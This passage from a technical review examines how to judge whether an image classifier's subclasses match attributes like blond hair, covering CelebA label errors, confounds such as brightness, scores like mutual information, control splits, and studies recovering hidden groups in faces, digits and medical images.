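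The opposite mistake is also possible, because blond hair itself makes a portrait brighter. Comparing women whose whole pictures are equally bright therefore removes some of the effect of the hair, and a network that groups women by hair colour could appear to group them by lighting. Measuring brightness in the background or on the skin would mostly avoid this.

Brightness is easy to compute from the pixels, but image resolution is easier to overlook. Saleknia and Sabokrou traced the differences between web collections to resolution, and found that networks could do well at identifying which collection an image came from even with computer-generated images that had no meaningful content. They also cite work showing that general-purpose networks record traces of file compression and of the camera model. An auditor can only compare images within groups defined by factors that somebody has thought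 to measure, and each added factor makes the groups smaller. Ten bands of brightness, with make-up and age as yes/no labels, give 40 groups, each with about 29 women from an average validation subclass. A gap that persists within these groups is better evidence of a match with hair, though only edited images can test whether the network relies on hair.

### How far to trust CelebA's labels

The counts so far are based on labels assumed to be correct. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images, and the two disagreed about blond hair in 101 images and brown hair in 284. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same photograph with different cropping, brightness or other edits. Both images in a pair should have the same labels, but the dataset's own blond labels differ in 112 pairs.

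A separate audit, by Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, had three people check 50 images with each label and 50 without it.

| Attribute | Disagreements between two people, of 1,000 | Contradictory pairs, of 5,068 | Labels the three evaluators agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 96% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 100% |
| Gray Hair | 37 | 49 | 98% |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | 94% |
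| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 94% |
| Black Hair | 232 | 270 | 87% |
| Brown Hair | 284 | 376 | 90% |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 83% |

The first two columns measure different things. Two people can disagree because nobody told them where light brown ends and blond begins. A labeller who always draws the line in the same odd place will produce no contradictory pairs, so the pairs understate the error. The last column is based on 100 images per attribute. For blond hair, three of the 50 "blond" images and three of the 50 others were labelled wrongly, so the true error rate in each group could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 per cent.

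Across all 40 attributes, Terhörst and colleagues put the accuracy of the labels at 85 per cent. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates that 15 per cent of CelebA's images, about 30,000, are mislabelled. The two error rates match only by coincidence, because the first counts labels in samples with as many positives as negatives and the second counts images. The second paper also describes a way to find errors, which is to train a classifier on part of the data, predict the labels of the rest, and rank images by how badly the predictions conflict with the existing labels. Errors were about 4.5 times as common in the top 100 as overall, so roughly two thirds of those images were mislabelled.

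#### Random errors

Suppose labellers mark a share α of non-blond women as blond and miss a share β of blond women, at the same rates in every subclass. If the true blond share of a subclass is *p*, the labels will show

$$q=(1-\beta)p+\alpha(1-p)=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)p.$$

The α in front is the same for the subclass and the class, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$q_k-q_{\text{class}}=(1-\alpha-\beta)(p_k-p_{\text{class}}).$$

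Random labelling errors shrink every gap between a subclass and its class by the same factor. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are both 5 per cent. A subclass that is truly 60 per cent blond will then appear to be 59 per cent blond, and a class that is truly 24 per cent blond will appear to be 26.6 per cent blond. The subclass's lift, which is the ratio of the two percentages, falls from 2.5 to 2.2.

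If the two kinds of error are equally common, at rate *e*, and two labellings are independent, they disagree in 2*e*(1 − *e*) of cases. For blond hair, this gives an error rate of about 1 per cent from the duplicate pairs and about 5 per cent from the two people's disagreements, so gaps shrink by 2 to 11 per cent. For brown hair, the rates are about 4 and 17 per cent, so gaps shrink by 8 to 34 per cent. Label errors alone could therefore make the bar for brown hair lower than the bar for blond hair.

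Wrong labels reduce lift most for rare attributes. If 2 per cent of men and 12 per cent of one male subclass are truly blond, the true lift is 6. With the same 5 per cent error rates, 6.8 and 15.8 per cent will be labelled blond, a lift of 2.3.

Errors in the class label can instead produce a match. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled "Male" and found that 4.2 per cent were wrong. At that rate, about 355 of the 8,458 "men" in the validation set would be women, and if a quarter of them were blond, they would make up roughly half of the 182 "blond men". The true number is probably lower, because the network that Müller and colleagues trained disagreed with only about 300 validation labels altogether, and Terhörst and colleagues found no errors in their 50 "Male" images. Still, a male subclass with an unusual number of blonds could easily be a collection of mislabelled women, and the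 182 photographs can be checked by eye quickly.

#### Errors that follow the lighting

If the error rates differ between subclasses, there is no longer a shared factor, and wrong labels can create a false gap. Suppose 20 per cent of women are blond in both bright and dark photographs. In bright photographs, labellers call 15 per cent of the other women blond, mostly those with light brown hair. In dark ones, they miss 30 per cent of the blondes. The share of women labelled blond is then 20 + 0.15 × 80 = 32 per cent in bright photographs and 0.7 × 20 = 14 per cent in dark ones. A subclass of bright photographs would look like a blond subclass, although its true share of blond women is no higher than in the dark photographs.

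Wu and colleagues point out that duplicates often differ in brightness. If brightness makes the "blond" label more likely, the brighter copy in their 112 contradictory pairs should have that label more often, but they don't report that count. Comparing photographs within bands of brightness would expose the false match here too, since every bright photograph has the same inflated chance of the label.

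A more direct remedy is to relabel. The auditor can draw 200 images from the subclass and 200 from the rest of the class, mix them, and ask people to label them without knowing which group each image came from. The labellers will still make mistakes, and the lighting may still mislead them, so it helps to give them a written definition and an "unclear" option. Wu and colleagues found they needed such a third value when they relabelled another attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open.

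The identity labels an auditor needs to resample people also contain errors. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found different people merged under one name in CelebA, among them Jennifer Lopez and Jennifer Driver. Merging a few people does little harm to a confidence interval, but splitting one person between two names is worse because it can put the same person in both halves of the data.

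### One score for the whole split

Seven hundred and eighty bars are hard to take in, and several scores reduce a split to a single number. Purity is the most familiar, and it has two common definitions. If $m_k$ is the number of images in subclass *k* with that subclass's most common label, out of $n_k$, and there are *K* subclasses and *n* images, then

$$\text{overall purity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k m_k,\qquad \text{average purity}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{m_k}{n_k}.$$

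Overall purity and average purity per cluster are equal when the clusters are the same size, but they can differ widely when the sizes vary. Suppose 900 images of women fall in one cluster, where half are blond, and another 100 fall in ten clusters of ten, each all blond or all not blond. Overall purity is 55 per cent, but average purity is 95 per cent because it counts every cluster equally, whatever its size.

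With either definition, purity is nearly useless for blond hair. In a random split of CelebA's women into ten large groups, "not blond" is the most common label in every group, so purity is about 76 per cent. Purity would be the same if one subclass were 45 per cent blond and another 5 per cent, because "not blond" would still be the majority label in both. Purity also requires labels that exclude each other, and most of CelebA's labels don't.

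#### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how many bits the subclass *S* tells about an attribute *A*:

$$I(S;A)=\sum_{s,a}P(s,a)\log_2\frac{P(s,a)}{P(s)P(a)}.$$

The mutual information between subclass and blond hair is zero when every subclass has the same share of blond women. Its maximum is the entropy of blond hair among women in the training set, which is 0.80 bits. If one of ten subclasses is 60 per cent blond and the other nine have equal shares, the mutual information is 0.048 bits. If four subclasses are each 60 per cent blond and together hold nearly all the blond women, it is 0.39 bits. The tallest bar in a chart of blond share by subclass is at 60 per cent in both cases, although the second split gives eight times as much information.

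In a finite sample, even a random split has some mutual information, and the amount grows with the number of groups. For the 11,409 women in the validation set, ten random groups would average about 0.0006 bits, which is negligible, but a thousand random groups would average about 0.06, more than the real match in the first example. Adjusted mutual information subtracts this:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{M-E[I]},$$

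where *E*[*I*] is the average for random splits with the same group sizes and *M* is an upper limit. A random split scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Authors choose *M* differently, and the choice matters here. A common one is the average of the two entropies, which for ten equal subclasses and blond hair is (3.32 + 0.80) / 2, or 2.06 bits. Even a split that revealed hair colour perfectly would then score only about 0.39. Dividing by the attribute's own 0.80 bits suits this question better.

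#### Predicting the subclass from all the attributes

Adding up the mutual information of 39 attributes would count "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick" almost twice. Counting every combination is impossible, since there are more than 500 billion. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, get around this by turning the usual probe round. Instead of predicting an attribute from the features, a simple linear model predicts an image's cluster from its complete list of attributes, *y*. The information is

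$$I(S;y)=H(S)-H(S\mid y)\ \ge\ H(S)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 q(s_i\mid y_i),$$

where *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the clusters and *q* is the probability that the model gives to the correct cluster. The model learns from some images and the sum runs over others, which stops it from scoring well by memorising. With ten equal subclasses, *H*(*S*) is 3.32 bits. If the model typically gives the correct subclass a probability of 0.2, the sum averages 2.32, and the attributes supply about 1 bit. A better model could only find more, so apart from sampling error this is a lower limit.

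The reverse probe can detect combinations of attributes. In an example from the paper, a network places red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four tight clusters, arranged so that no straight line separates red from blue. An ordinary linear probe for colour is right half the time, no better than chance. The reverse probe predicts all four clusters, because each combination of colour and shape identifies one cluster. Combinations also mattered with real photographs. Two clusters both showed French horns, and the reverse probe could distinguish them only after Laina and colleagues added labels for people, because one cluster showed players and the other mostly didn't.

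The method would miss the diagonal split, which puts smiling blondes and unsmiling dark-haired women in one subclass and everyone else in the other. Hair color and smiling together determine the subclass completely, but the score is zero because neither attribute is predictive alone and a linear model can't represent this combination of them. Adding the product of the two attributes as an extra input would fix this, but someone would have to think of including it.

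Laina and colleagues applied the method to networks trained without labels, grouping ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters for each network. Among those built on ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 had the best adjusted score, 64 per cent, compared with 79 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. Two of their other results matter for subclass heads. First, SeLa, which trains a network to form groups of about equal size, scored 32 per cent on its own groups and 37 when k-means clustered the same network's features. Forcing groups to be equal in size seems to make them less meaningful, which is consistent with the ceilings on blond men. Second, scores dropped on ObjectNet, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult. One network's normalised score fell from 60 to 27, so labels that explain clusters in one collection may explain much less in another.

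No published study seems to have used reverse probing on the subclasses of a face classifier, though it would be easy. The probe would use the 39 attributes to predict which of ten female subclasses an image belongs to, and it would be tested on images of people who are not in the training set. I would add measured brightness as a fortieth input. Fitting the probe first with brightness alone and then with all forty inputs would show how much the attribute labels explain beyond brightness.

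### Splits to compare against

Each of these scores needs a baseline. Four kinds of control split are easy to make, and each rules out a different explanation for a match.

**Shuffled assignments.** The auditor keeps the subclass sizes fixed and reassigns the images at random within each sex, several thousand times. Recording the largest of the 780 gaps in each shuffle corrects for multiple comparisons and accounts for correlations between attributes. If *r* of the *B* shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (*r* + 1) / (*B* + 1). Each person's photographs should be kept together, for instance by swapping the complete lists of assignments between two people with the same number of photographs. The auditor can also shuffle only within bands of brightness, to test for a match beyond what lighting explains. The permutation tests in the CelebA study of a "Smiling"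 classifier didn't involve subclasses, and no one appears to have published a result for subclass splits.

**Pixel colour.** Sorting the women by the average colour of their photographs and splitting the list into ten equal groups takes a few minutes and doesn't require a network. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a subclass head either. The closest results are Saleknia and Sabokrou's work on image resolution and Mehta and Bonner's finding that labels based on pixel statistics led to a poor match with brain responses.

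**An untrained network.** A network with the same design but random weights still responds to edges and colours, so clusters of its features can match attributes to some extent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparison with such networks as a standard test and reports that, for probes, it removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also lists earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random networks. An auditor needs at least 19 random networks to reach a p-value of 0.05, because the smallest possible value with 19 is 1/20. If clusters from the untrained networks also match blond hair, the trained network's subclass still matches it, but the match can't be attributed to training on "male" and "female". Published results for subclass splits are again missing.

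There is a little evidence on how new seeds affect the results. Accuracy on planted categories varied noticeably between runs, but accuracy doesn't measure how much the runs agree with each other, since two runs that are each 65 per cent correct may be wrong about different images. Laina and colleagues report spreads of only about 0.1 points, but they reran k-means on the same features and never retrained the network, so their figures don't show how much retraining would change the results.

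### What sparse autoencoders show about seeds

Researchers have studied reproducibility much more closely for sparse autoencoders, almost always on language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the incoming weights and the outgoing weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of features on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent on the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

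Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Yet its closest counterpart in the other run responded to odd characters inside words. So a clear name is poor evidence that a group would appear again in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that a feature had on average a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Their rule for a match is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, and the model is different, so the two sets of figures don't conflict. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable features did little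 damage to the autoencoder's reconstructions, even when four times as many were removed.

The unstable features also occupied much the same region of feature space from run to run, but their directions within it differed. Something similar could easily happen with faces, with one run splitting women by hair and another by smile, even though both networks encode hair equally well. An auditor who finds a blond subclass in only three runs of ten should try a linear probe on the other seven before concluding that those networks do not encode hair.

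Models with similar overall performance may not have found the same groups. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). With 5 million tokens, one type reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as it did with 500 million, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched those from the longer training. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Similarly, classifiers with a subclass head had the same accuracy on CIFAR-2x5 whether the subclasses were in use or mostly dead.

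Ten large subclasses may well be more stable than thousands of small features. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as the number of features grew, which is some evidence for this, but nobody has published the comparison for a face classifier. It would need perhaps ten networks and two measurements: what percentage of each network's blondest subclass is blond, and how many images those subclasses have in common. The percentage can be stable even when the images differ. Suppose two runs each produce a subclass with a tenth of the women, 60 per cent of them blond, and the subclasses are alike only in hair colour. A blond woman in the first subclass has a 25 per cent chance of being in the second, and any other woman in the first has about a 5 per cent chance. Both subclasses would be named "blond", but they would share only about 17 per cent of their images. Random subclasses of the same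 size would share 10 per cent.

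## Known hidden groups in photographs and medical images

Searching 39 attributes for one that matches a cluster makes a chance match more likely. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing one labelled group in advance, hiding its labels during training, and checking whether a cluster recovers it. Sohoni and colleagues ran this test on four datasets with GEORGE, which clusters a trained classifier's features within each class.

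### What GEORGE recovered

Two of the datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA classes were blond and non-blond faces. In the third dataset, undersampled MNIST, the classes were the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and Sohoni and colleagues removed 95 per cent of the 8s to make them rare. The fourth, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), contains images of benign and malignant skin lesions.

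For each hidden group, they took the cluster that matched it best and computed its precision (the attribute proportion) and its recall (the coverage).

| Hidden group | Base rate in its class | Runs reaching both thresholds | Precision threshold | Recall threshold | Rough share of the class in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 80% | 54% | 74% | 2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 100% | 19% | 91% | 24% |
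| Landbirds on water | 5% | 100% | 33% | 93% | 14% |
| Benign lesions, no coloured patch | 48% | 100% | 99% | 59% | 29% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 77% | 92% | 27% |
| Blond men | 6% | 100% | 14% | 88% | 38% |
| Blond men, features from BiT | 6% | 100% | 93% | 68% | 4% |

The precision and recall figures are thresholds, not averages. In 80 per cent of the runs on digits, for example, some cluster was at least 54 per cent 8s and contained at least 74 per cent of all the 8s. Each dataset had ten runs except CelebA, which had five, so the "100%" for blond men means five out of five. All the figures describe training images. The last column is the base rate times recall divided by precision, and it is approximate because precision and recall are thresholds.

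Every cluster has a higher share of its group than the class does, but how closely the clusters match the groups varies widely. The 8s are 45 times as common in their cluster as in their class. The combined clusters for lesions without a patch match that group with precision above 99 per cent and recall above 97 per cent. In both Waterbirds rows, however, most of the birds in the cluster are on the expected background.

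Clusters that match the known groups poorly can still help repair a classifier. Retraining with the clusters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent, even though waterbirds on land made up only about a fifth of one cluster.

Garg and colleagues report similar tests for their method, which sends misclassified images to a "hard" branch. The hard branches contained 82 per cent of landbirds on water, 73 per cent of blond men, 71 per cent of 8s and 47 per cent of benign lesions without a patch. These coverage figures mean little without the size of the branch. If a hard branch held a tenth of CelebA's blond faces, 73 per cent of the blond men would make up only about 42 per cent of it.

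### The cluster with the blond men

A recall of 88 per cent sounds like success, but at 14 per cent precision the cluster has to be large. If blond men are 6 per cent of the blond class, it contains

$$\frac{0.06\times0.88}{0.14}\approx 38\%$$

of the class. The exact training counts from Chakraborty and colleagues bring this down to 36 per cent. The cluster would then have about 1,220 men and 7,500 women, or a third of all the blond women in the training set.

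No cluster of that size could be more than 16 per cent male, because there aren't enough blond men. The cluster comes close to this limit, so the problem is that it's far too big. Someone who looked at ten random photographs from it would see one or two men on average, and would see none about one time in five, so "blond men" would be a poor name for the cluster.

The CelebA cluster that contains the blond men might be better named "blond people who are hard to classify". On CelebA, GEORGE's standard version clusters only the loss component, which roughly ranks the faces by difficulty. The classifier correctly labelled 56.7 per cent of the test images in the worst cluster. If this is the cluster with the men in it, they can't account for all the errors, and more than a quarter of the cluster must be women wrongly classified as not blond.

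The match improved greatly when Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, the separately trained network, instead of the classifier's own. The cluster had 93 per cent precision and 68 per cent recall, which works out to about 940 men and 70 women. BiT's features also divided the non-blond faces by sex with about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing "woman".

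### Whose features match the attribute

The better match describes BiT's features, not the classifier's. The 14 per cent doesn't show that the classifier lacks information about sex. The classifier was right about only 40.3 per cent of blond men, compared with 95.7 per cent of all faces, so by Sohoni and colleagues' own argument the men must be partly separable in its features. The clustering methods also differed. The classifier's clustering used a single number per image and a Gaussian mixture, while BiT's used 2,048 numbers and k-means. Clustering the classifier's complete feature vectors with k-means would be a fairer comparison, and a linear probe for sex would be better still.

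BiT did worse on the other three datasets. On the digits, for instance, it never put the 8s in their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that what a network learns from its own task is important for these datasets. This makes sense for handwriting, because separating the digits 5 to 9 from 0 to 4 requires recognising the shape of an 8, and classifying general images rarely does. Skin lesions are probably also unlike most of the images BiT was trained on.

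The explanation fits Waterbirds less well, since land and water are common in photographs. Using CLIP's features, Luo and colleagues did find small clusters of birds on the unexpected background, two of them with 25 training images each. General-purpose features can therefore work on Waterbirds, though perhaps not BiT's, or not with so few clusters. CLIP's features worked less well on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs with sofas, beds, benches or bikes, where purity was 72.5 per cent.

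The classifier's design also affects how well the hidden groups separate. On undersampled MNIST, Sohoni and colleagues found that a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, separated the digits clearly. A fully connected network given the same images and labels separated them much less.

### Groups that nobody had set out to find

The biopsy row in the table is a slightly different kind of test from the others because Sohoni and colleagues defined the group after seeing the clusters. In seven of ten runs, GEORGE divided the benign lesions without a patch into separate clusters. Sohoni and colleagues then checked the archive's record of how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis. At least 77 per cent of the images in one cluster had required histopathology (a biopsy examined by a pathologist), compared with under 7 per cent in each of the other clusters.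 The precision and recall for this group are therefore exploratory and still need testing on new data.

The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for benign lesions without a patch, and 0.875 for those that needed a biopsy. If most of a hospital's patients had difficult lesions and it set the classifier's threshold based on the overall figure, it would miss more cancers than it expected.

Still, "needed a biopsy" describes a doctor's decision, and the images may have something else in common. The archive combines several sources, and the benign images with a patch are exactly those from one repository, SONIC. A cluster of benign images with patches is therefore also a cluster of SONIC images, and the camera or file processing could have contributed to the match. If other sources differ in how often they confirm a diagnosis by biopsy, the biopsy cluster could also partly reflect where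 the images came from. Comparing biopsy rates inside and outside the cluster, separately for each source, would test this.

GEORGE also split the 7s in undersampled MNIST into two styles, with and without a bar through the stem, in six of ten runs. The classifier correctly labelled fewer than 90 per cent of the images in the small cluster of crossed 7s. Anyone can check the name "crossed 7s" by looking at the images, and counting the barred 7s in each cluster would give the name's precision and recall.

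### What makes a name convincing

Some good evidence supports the biopsy name, despite the doubt about sources. The name comes from records that the clustering didn't use, the gap between 77 and 7 per cent is large, and most of the runs produced a similar cluster. Sohoni and colleagues could have strengthened the evidence by fixing the name after one run and testing it on the other nine.

Names that come only from browsing images are much weaker evidence. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) divided CelebA faces that a blond/non-blond classifier was unsure about into three clusters and inspected 50 images from each. It summarised one cluster as "masculine features", such as a larger chin on a man or a woman, short hair, or hair tied tightly back. Most collections of faces include some that fit at least one of these descriptions.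 CelebA's "Male" label can't confirm the name, because "masculine features" isn't the same group as "men". To check the name, someone would have to label chins and hairstyles without knowing which cluster each face came from.

A cluster's name is more convincing if it was chosen before clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues knew that their pneumothorax classifier did badly on X-rays without a chest drain before they applied k-means to its features. They then selected two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84 per cent of the low-error cluster and 17 per cent of the high-error one, compared with 80 per cent of all the pneumothorax cases.

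The same procedure failed on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The classifier's AUC was 0.98 for abnormal cases with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Yet implants appeared in 29 per cent of the high-error cluster and 26 per cent of the low-error cluster, and degenerative disease appeared in 12 and 8 per cent respectively. K-means can therefore fail to separate groups on which the classifier performs very differently. Wrong class labels may have contributed to the failure, since only 60 per cent of the cases with degenerative disease were labelled abnormal.

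### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Medical archives often record age, sex and how an image was taken, so researchers can compare discovered groups directly with this metadata. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* for a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. Their dataset has 223,228 chest X-rays, of which they kept 22,281 for testing.

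One study combined CLIP's features with the classifier's predictions, fitted a mixture model with 15 groups to a validation set, and assigned the test images to those groups. Unlike a subclass, each group can contain images both with and without the condition.

| Range across groups | 15 discovered groups | 17 metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
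| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Sensitivity (share of enlarged hearts detected) | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.91 |

These ranges come from the group-by-group results. The accuracy ranges in the abstract are slightly different, at 0.61–0.90 and 0.80–0.94. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 metadata groups differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining images.

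Bissoto and colleagues conclude that discovered groups reveal larger performance gaps than metadata groups do. Most of the extra range in accuracy comes from one group, A5. The classifier labelled almost every image in A5 as "enlarged", so it detected 98 per cent of the enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2 per cent of the others. Its accuracy on A5 was therefore about 61 per cent, the share of images in the group with enlarged hearts. The clustering used the predictions as an input, so it could form such a group whatever the X-rays showed. Grouping images with similar scores also tends to lower the AUC, because there is less difference between the scores to rank the images by.

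Without A5, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, hardly wider than the range for metadata. The sensitivity range remains much wider, from 0.10 to 0.77, although grouping by prediction probably widens it too.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe an extreme version of this problem. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10 per cent would make the classifier appear to fail on all such photographs. To address this, they propose writing down the group's name, collecting a new sample of images that fit it, and measuring the classifier's performance on that sample.

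#### Describing the groups

To describe each group, Bissoto and colleagues compared its metadata with that of all the other images. For yes/no attributes they used Cohen's *h*,

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2},$$

where $p_1$ is the attribute proportion inside the group and $p_2$ the proportion outside. They kept statistically significant differences of at least 0.3 in either direction. This is a fairly low bar for a name. If 59 per cent of the other patients were men, a group could qualify as "males" with 73 per cent.

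The groups were most clearly associated with how the image was taken, for example from the front or the side. Sex was only mildly associated with five groups. Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Groups A4 and A14 have nearly the same description, but their sensitivities were 0.39 and 0.15. They may differ in something the metadata doesn't record, although the margin of error for A4 is 18 points.

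One of the worst groups, A10, has a better-supported name. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in its images, and separate labels for 200 test images confirmed the association. They then retrained the classifier to do better on A10, and its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent. With at most 200 images, each figure has a standard error of at least 3 points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

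Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar network trained on medical images and text, changed many of the descriptions. Four of the new groups had positive associations with lung diseases, compared with none of the old ones. A group of older patients also appeared, and the association with body mass index disappeared. The classifier was the same, so these differences come from the change of network. A group with pacemakers appeared both times, which makes that description more credible.

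Bissoto and colleagues also planted two artefacts, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, each in 80 per cent of the positive training images and 20 per cent of the negative ones. Their method found separate groups for all four combinations. Like other tests with planted features, this one shows that the method can find conspicuous differences that help the classifier predict the label.

### A performance gap without a name

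*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* clusters images by how much of their contrast is in broad shapes and how much is in fine detail, without using network features. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in one hospital dataset, the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.645, while AUC in groups defined by age, sex or view ranged from 0.824 to 0.863.

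The researchers compared their clusters with random groups of the same sizes and mix of positive and negative cases, averaged over 50 seeds. Performance varied more between the real clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much, so image detail is associated with how well the classifier performs.

The researchers formed the group with the AUC of 0.645 by combining all the clusters with fewer than ten images, so its images are alike mainly in being unusual. In a Spanish dataset, results for the equivalent group were slightly better than average on two of three conditions. The researchers found no obvious visual or demographic explanation for the differences. The low AUC is a useful warning about unusual images, but it doesn't identify a feature that a doctor could look for.

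### Starting from the names

In CAPRA, the method from *Beyond Metadata*, researchers list properties such as age band or image quality before forming any groups, so the groups have names from the start. They train networks to predict these properties from images, use a small set of images with recorded metadata to correct the predicted probabilities, and then form groups from the corrected probabilities.

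To validate the groups, the researchers compared them with the recorded property most closely tied to the classifier's failures. This was age for retinal photographs, body location for skin lesions, and beam direction for chest X-rays. The table shows agreement with that property and, in brackets, normalised mutual information, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. ExMap, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction.

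| Source of the groups | Retina | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 37.6% (0.08) | 29.1% (0.12) | 72.2% (0.11) |
| ExMap | 37.4% (0.06) | 27.8% (0.11) | 84.2% (0.33) |
| CAPRA | 83.3% (0.60) | 81.7% (0.68) | 70.5% (0.43) |

CAPRA outperformed the other two methods by a large margin on images of retinas and skin lesions, but only CAPRA learned from labels for the properties in the test. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much a few labels help. On the retinal photographs, most of the improvement came as the share of images with metadata rose from 2 to 5 per cent. An auditor who can label that many images should probably do so for any property they already suspect.

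ExMap agreed with the labels on 84.2 per cent of chest X-rays, but always guessing the most common label might do about as well. In Bissoto and colleagues' test set, which comes from the same original collection, the beam passed from front to back in 84 per cent of the frontal images, and CAPRA's sample may have a similar mix.

The two studies also use opposite standards for a good group. Bissoto and colleagues treat large performance gaps between groups as a success, while *Beyond Metadata* treats smaller gaps as better when it compares splits. On chest X-rays, it reports gaps of 22.5 points for CAPRA, 63.1 for ExMap and 6.3 for the recorded metadata. A method that exposes a serious unrecorded failure would do well by Bissoto and colleagues' standard but badly by the one in *Beyond Metadata*.

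### What a benchmark can reward

Blond men became a standard test case because researchers had already labelled them and knew that classifiers did badly on them. A method gets credit for recovering that group but not for finding an unlabelled one, such as blond women in hats, even if the classifier fails on them too. Published recovery rates therefore cover the groups people thought to label, which are often conspicuous.

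Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained networks to fail on chosen combinations, such as images with both a square and a circle, so they knew every group that a method should find. The best method found 88 per cent of the groups, and about 2 per cent of the groups it proposed were false. On real photographs, with more lenient criteria, the best method found 48 per cent of the planted failures. They couldn't calculate a false discovery rate there because nobody can list every meaningful group in a collection of photographs, so a cluster that matches no label might be either noise or a failure that nobody had noticed.

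A method can score worse on a benchmark for finding a real but unlabelled group, as happened with the crossed 7s. Sohoni and colleagues used accuracy on the worst cluster to estimate accuracy on the worst labelled group, which for undersampled MNIST means the worst digit. The estimate was 92.3 per cent and the true figure was 93.9. They attribute the difference to the cluster of crossed 7s, a real group that the classifier handles badly.

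## Whether people and language models can name the subclasses

MNIST has no label for crossed 7s, but anyone who looks at a cluster of them can see what they have in common. Attribute tables miss groups like this, so some researchers ask people what they can see. In the most careful of these tests, Laina and colleagues (2020) had participants choose between two new images.

### Ten examples and two candidates

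The researchers used two networks, SeLa and MoCo, both trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. SeLa forms groups while it trains, but MoCo doesn't, so they clustered MoCo's features with k-means. There were 3,000 groups for each network.

In each trial, a paid online participant saw ten random images from one group and then chose between the two candidates. The wrong candidate (the distractor) came either from anywhere outside the group or from the most similar group, the one with the nearest average feature vector. Each figure below is the percentage of correct answers (the coherence) over ten groups, with 20 trials per group and three people per trial.

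| Purity | SeLa, random distractor | SeLa, similar distractor | MoCo, random distractor | MoCo, similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

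A group can be clear to people without matching any label. People picked the right image 97.2 per cent of the time for SeLa's groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, almost as often as for 20 of ImageNet's own categories (99.0 per cent). Purity here is based on entropy, not on the share of images with the same label, so a group in that range is as mixed as one divided equally among 16 to 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

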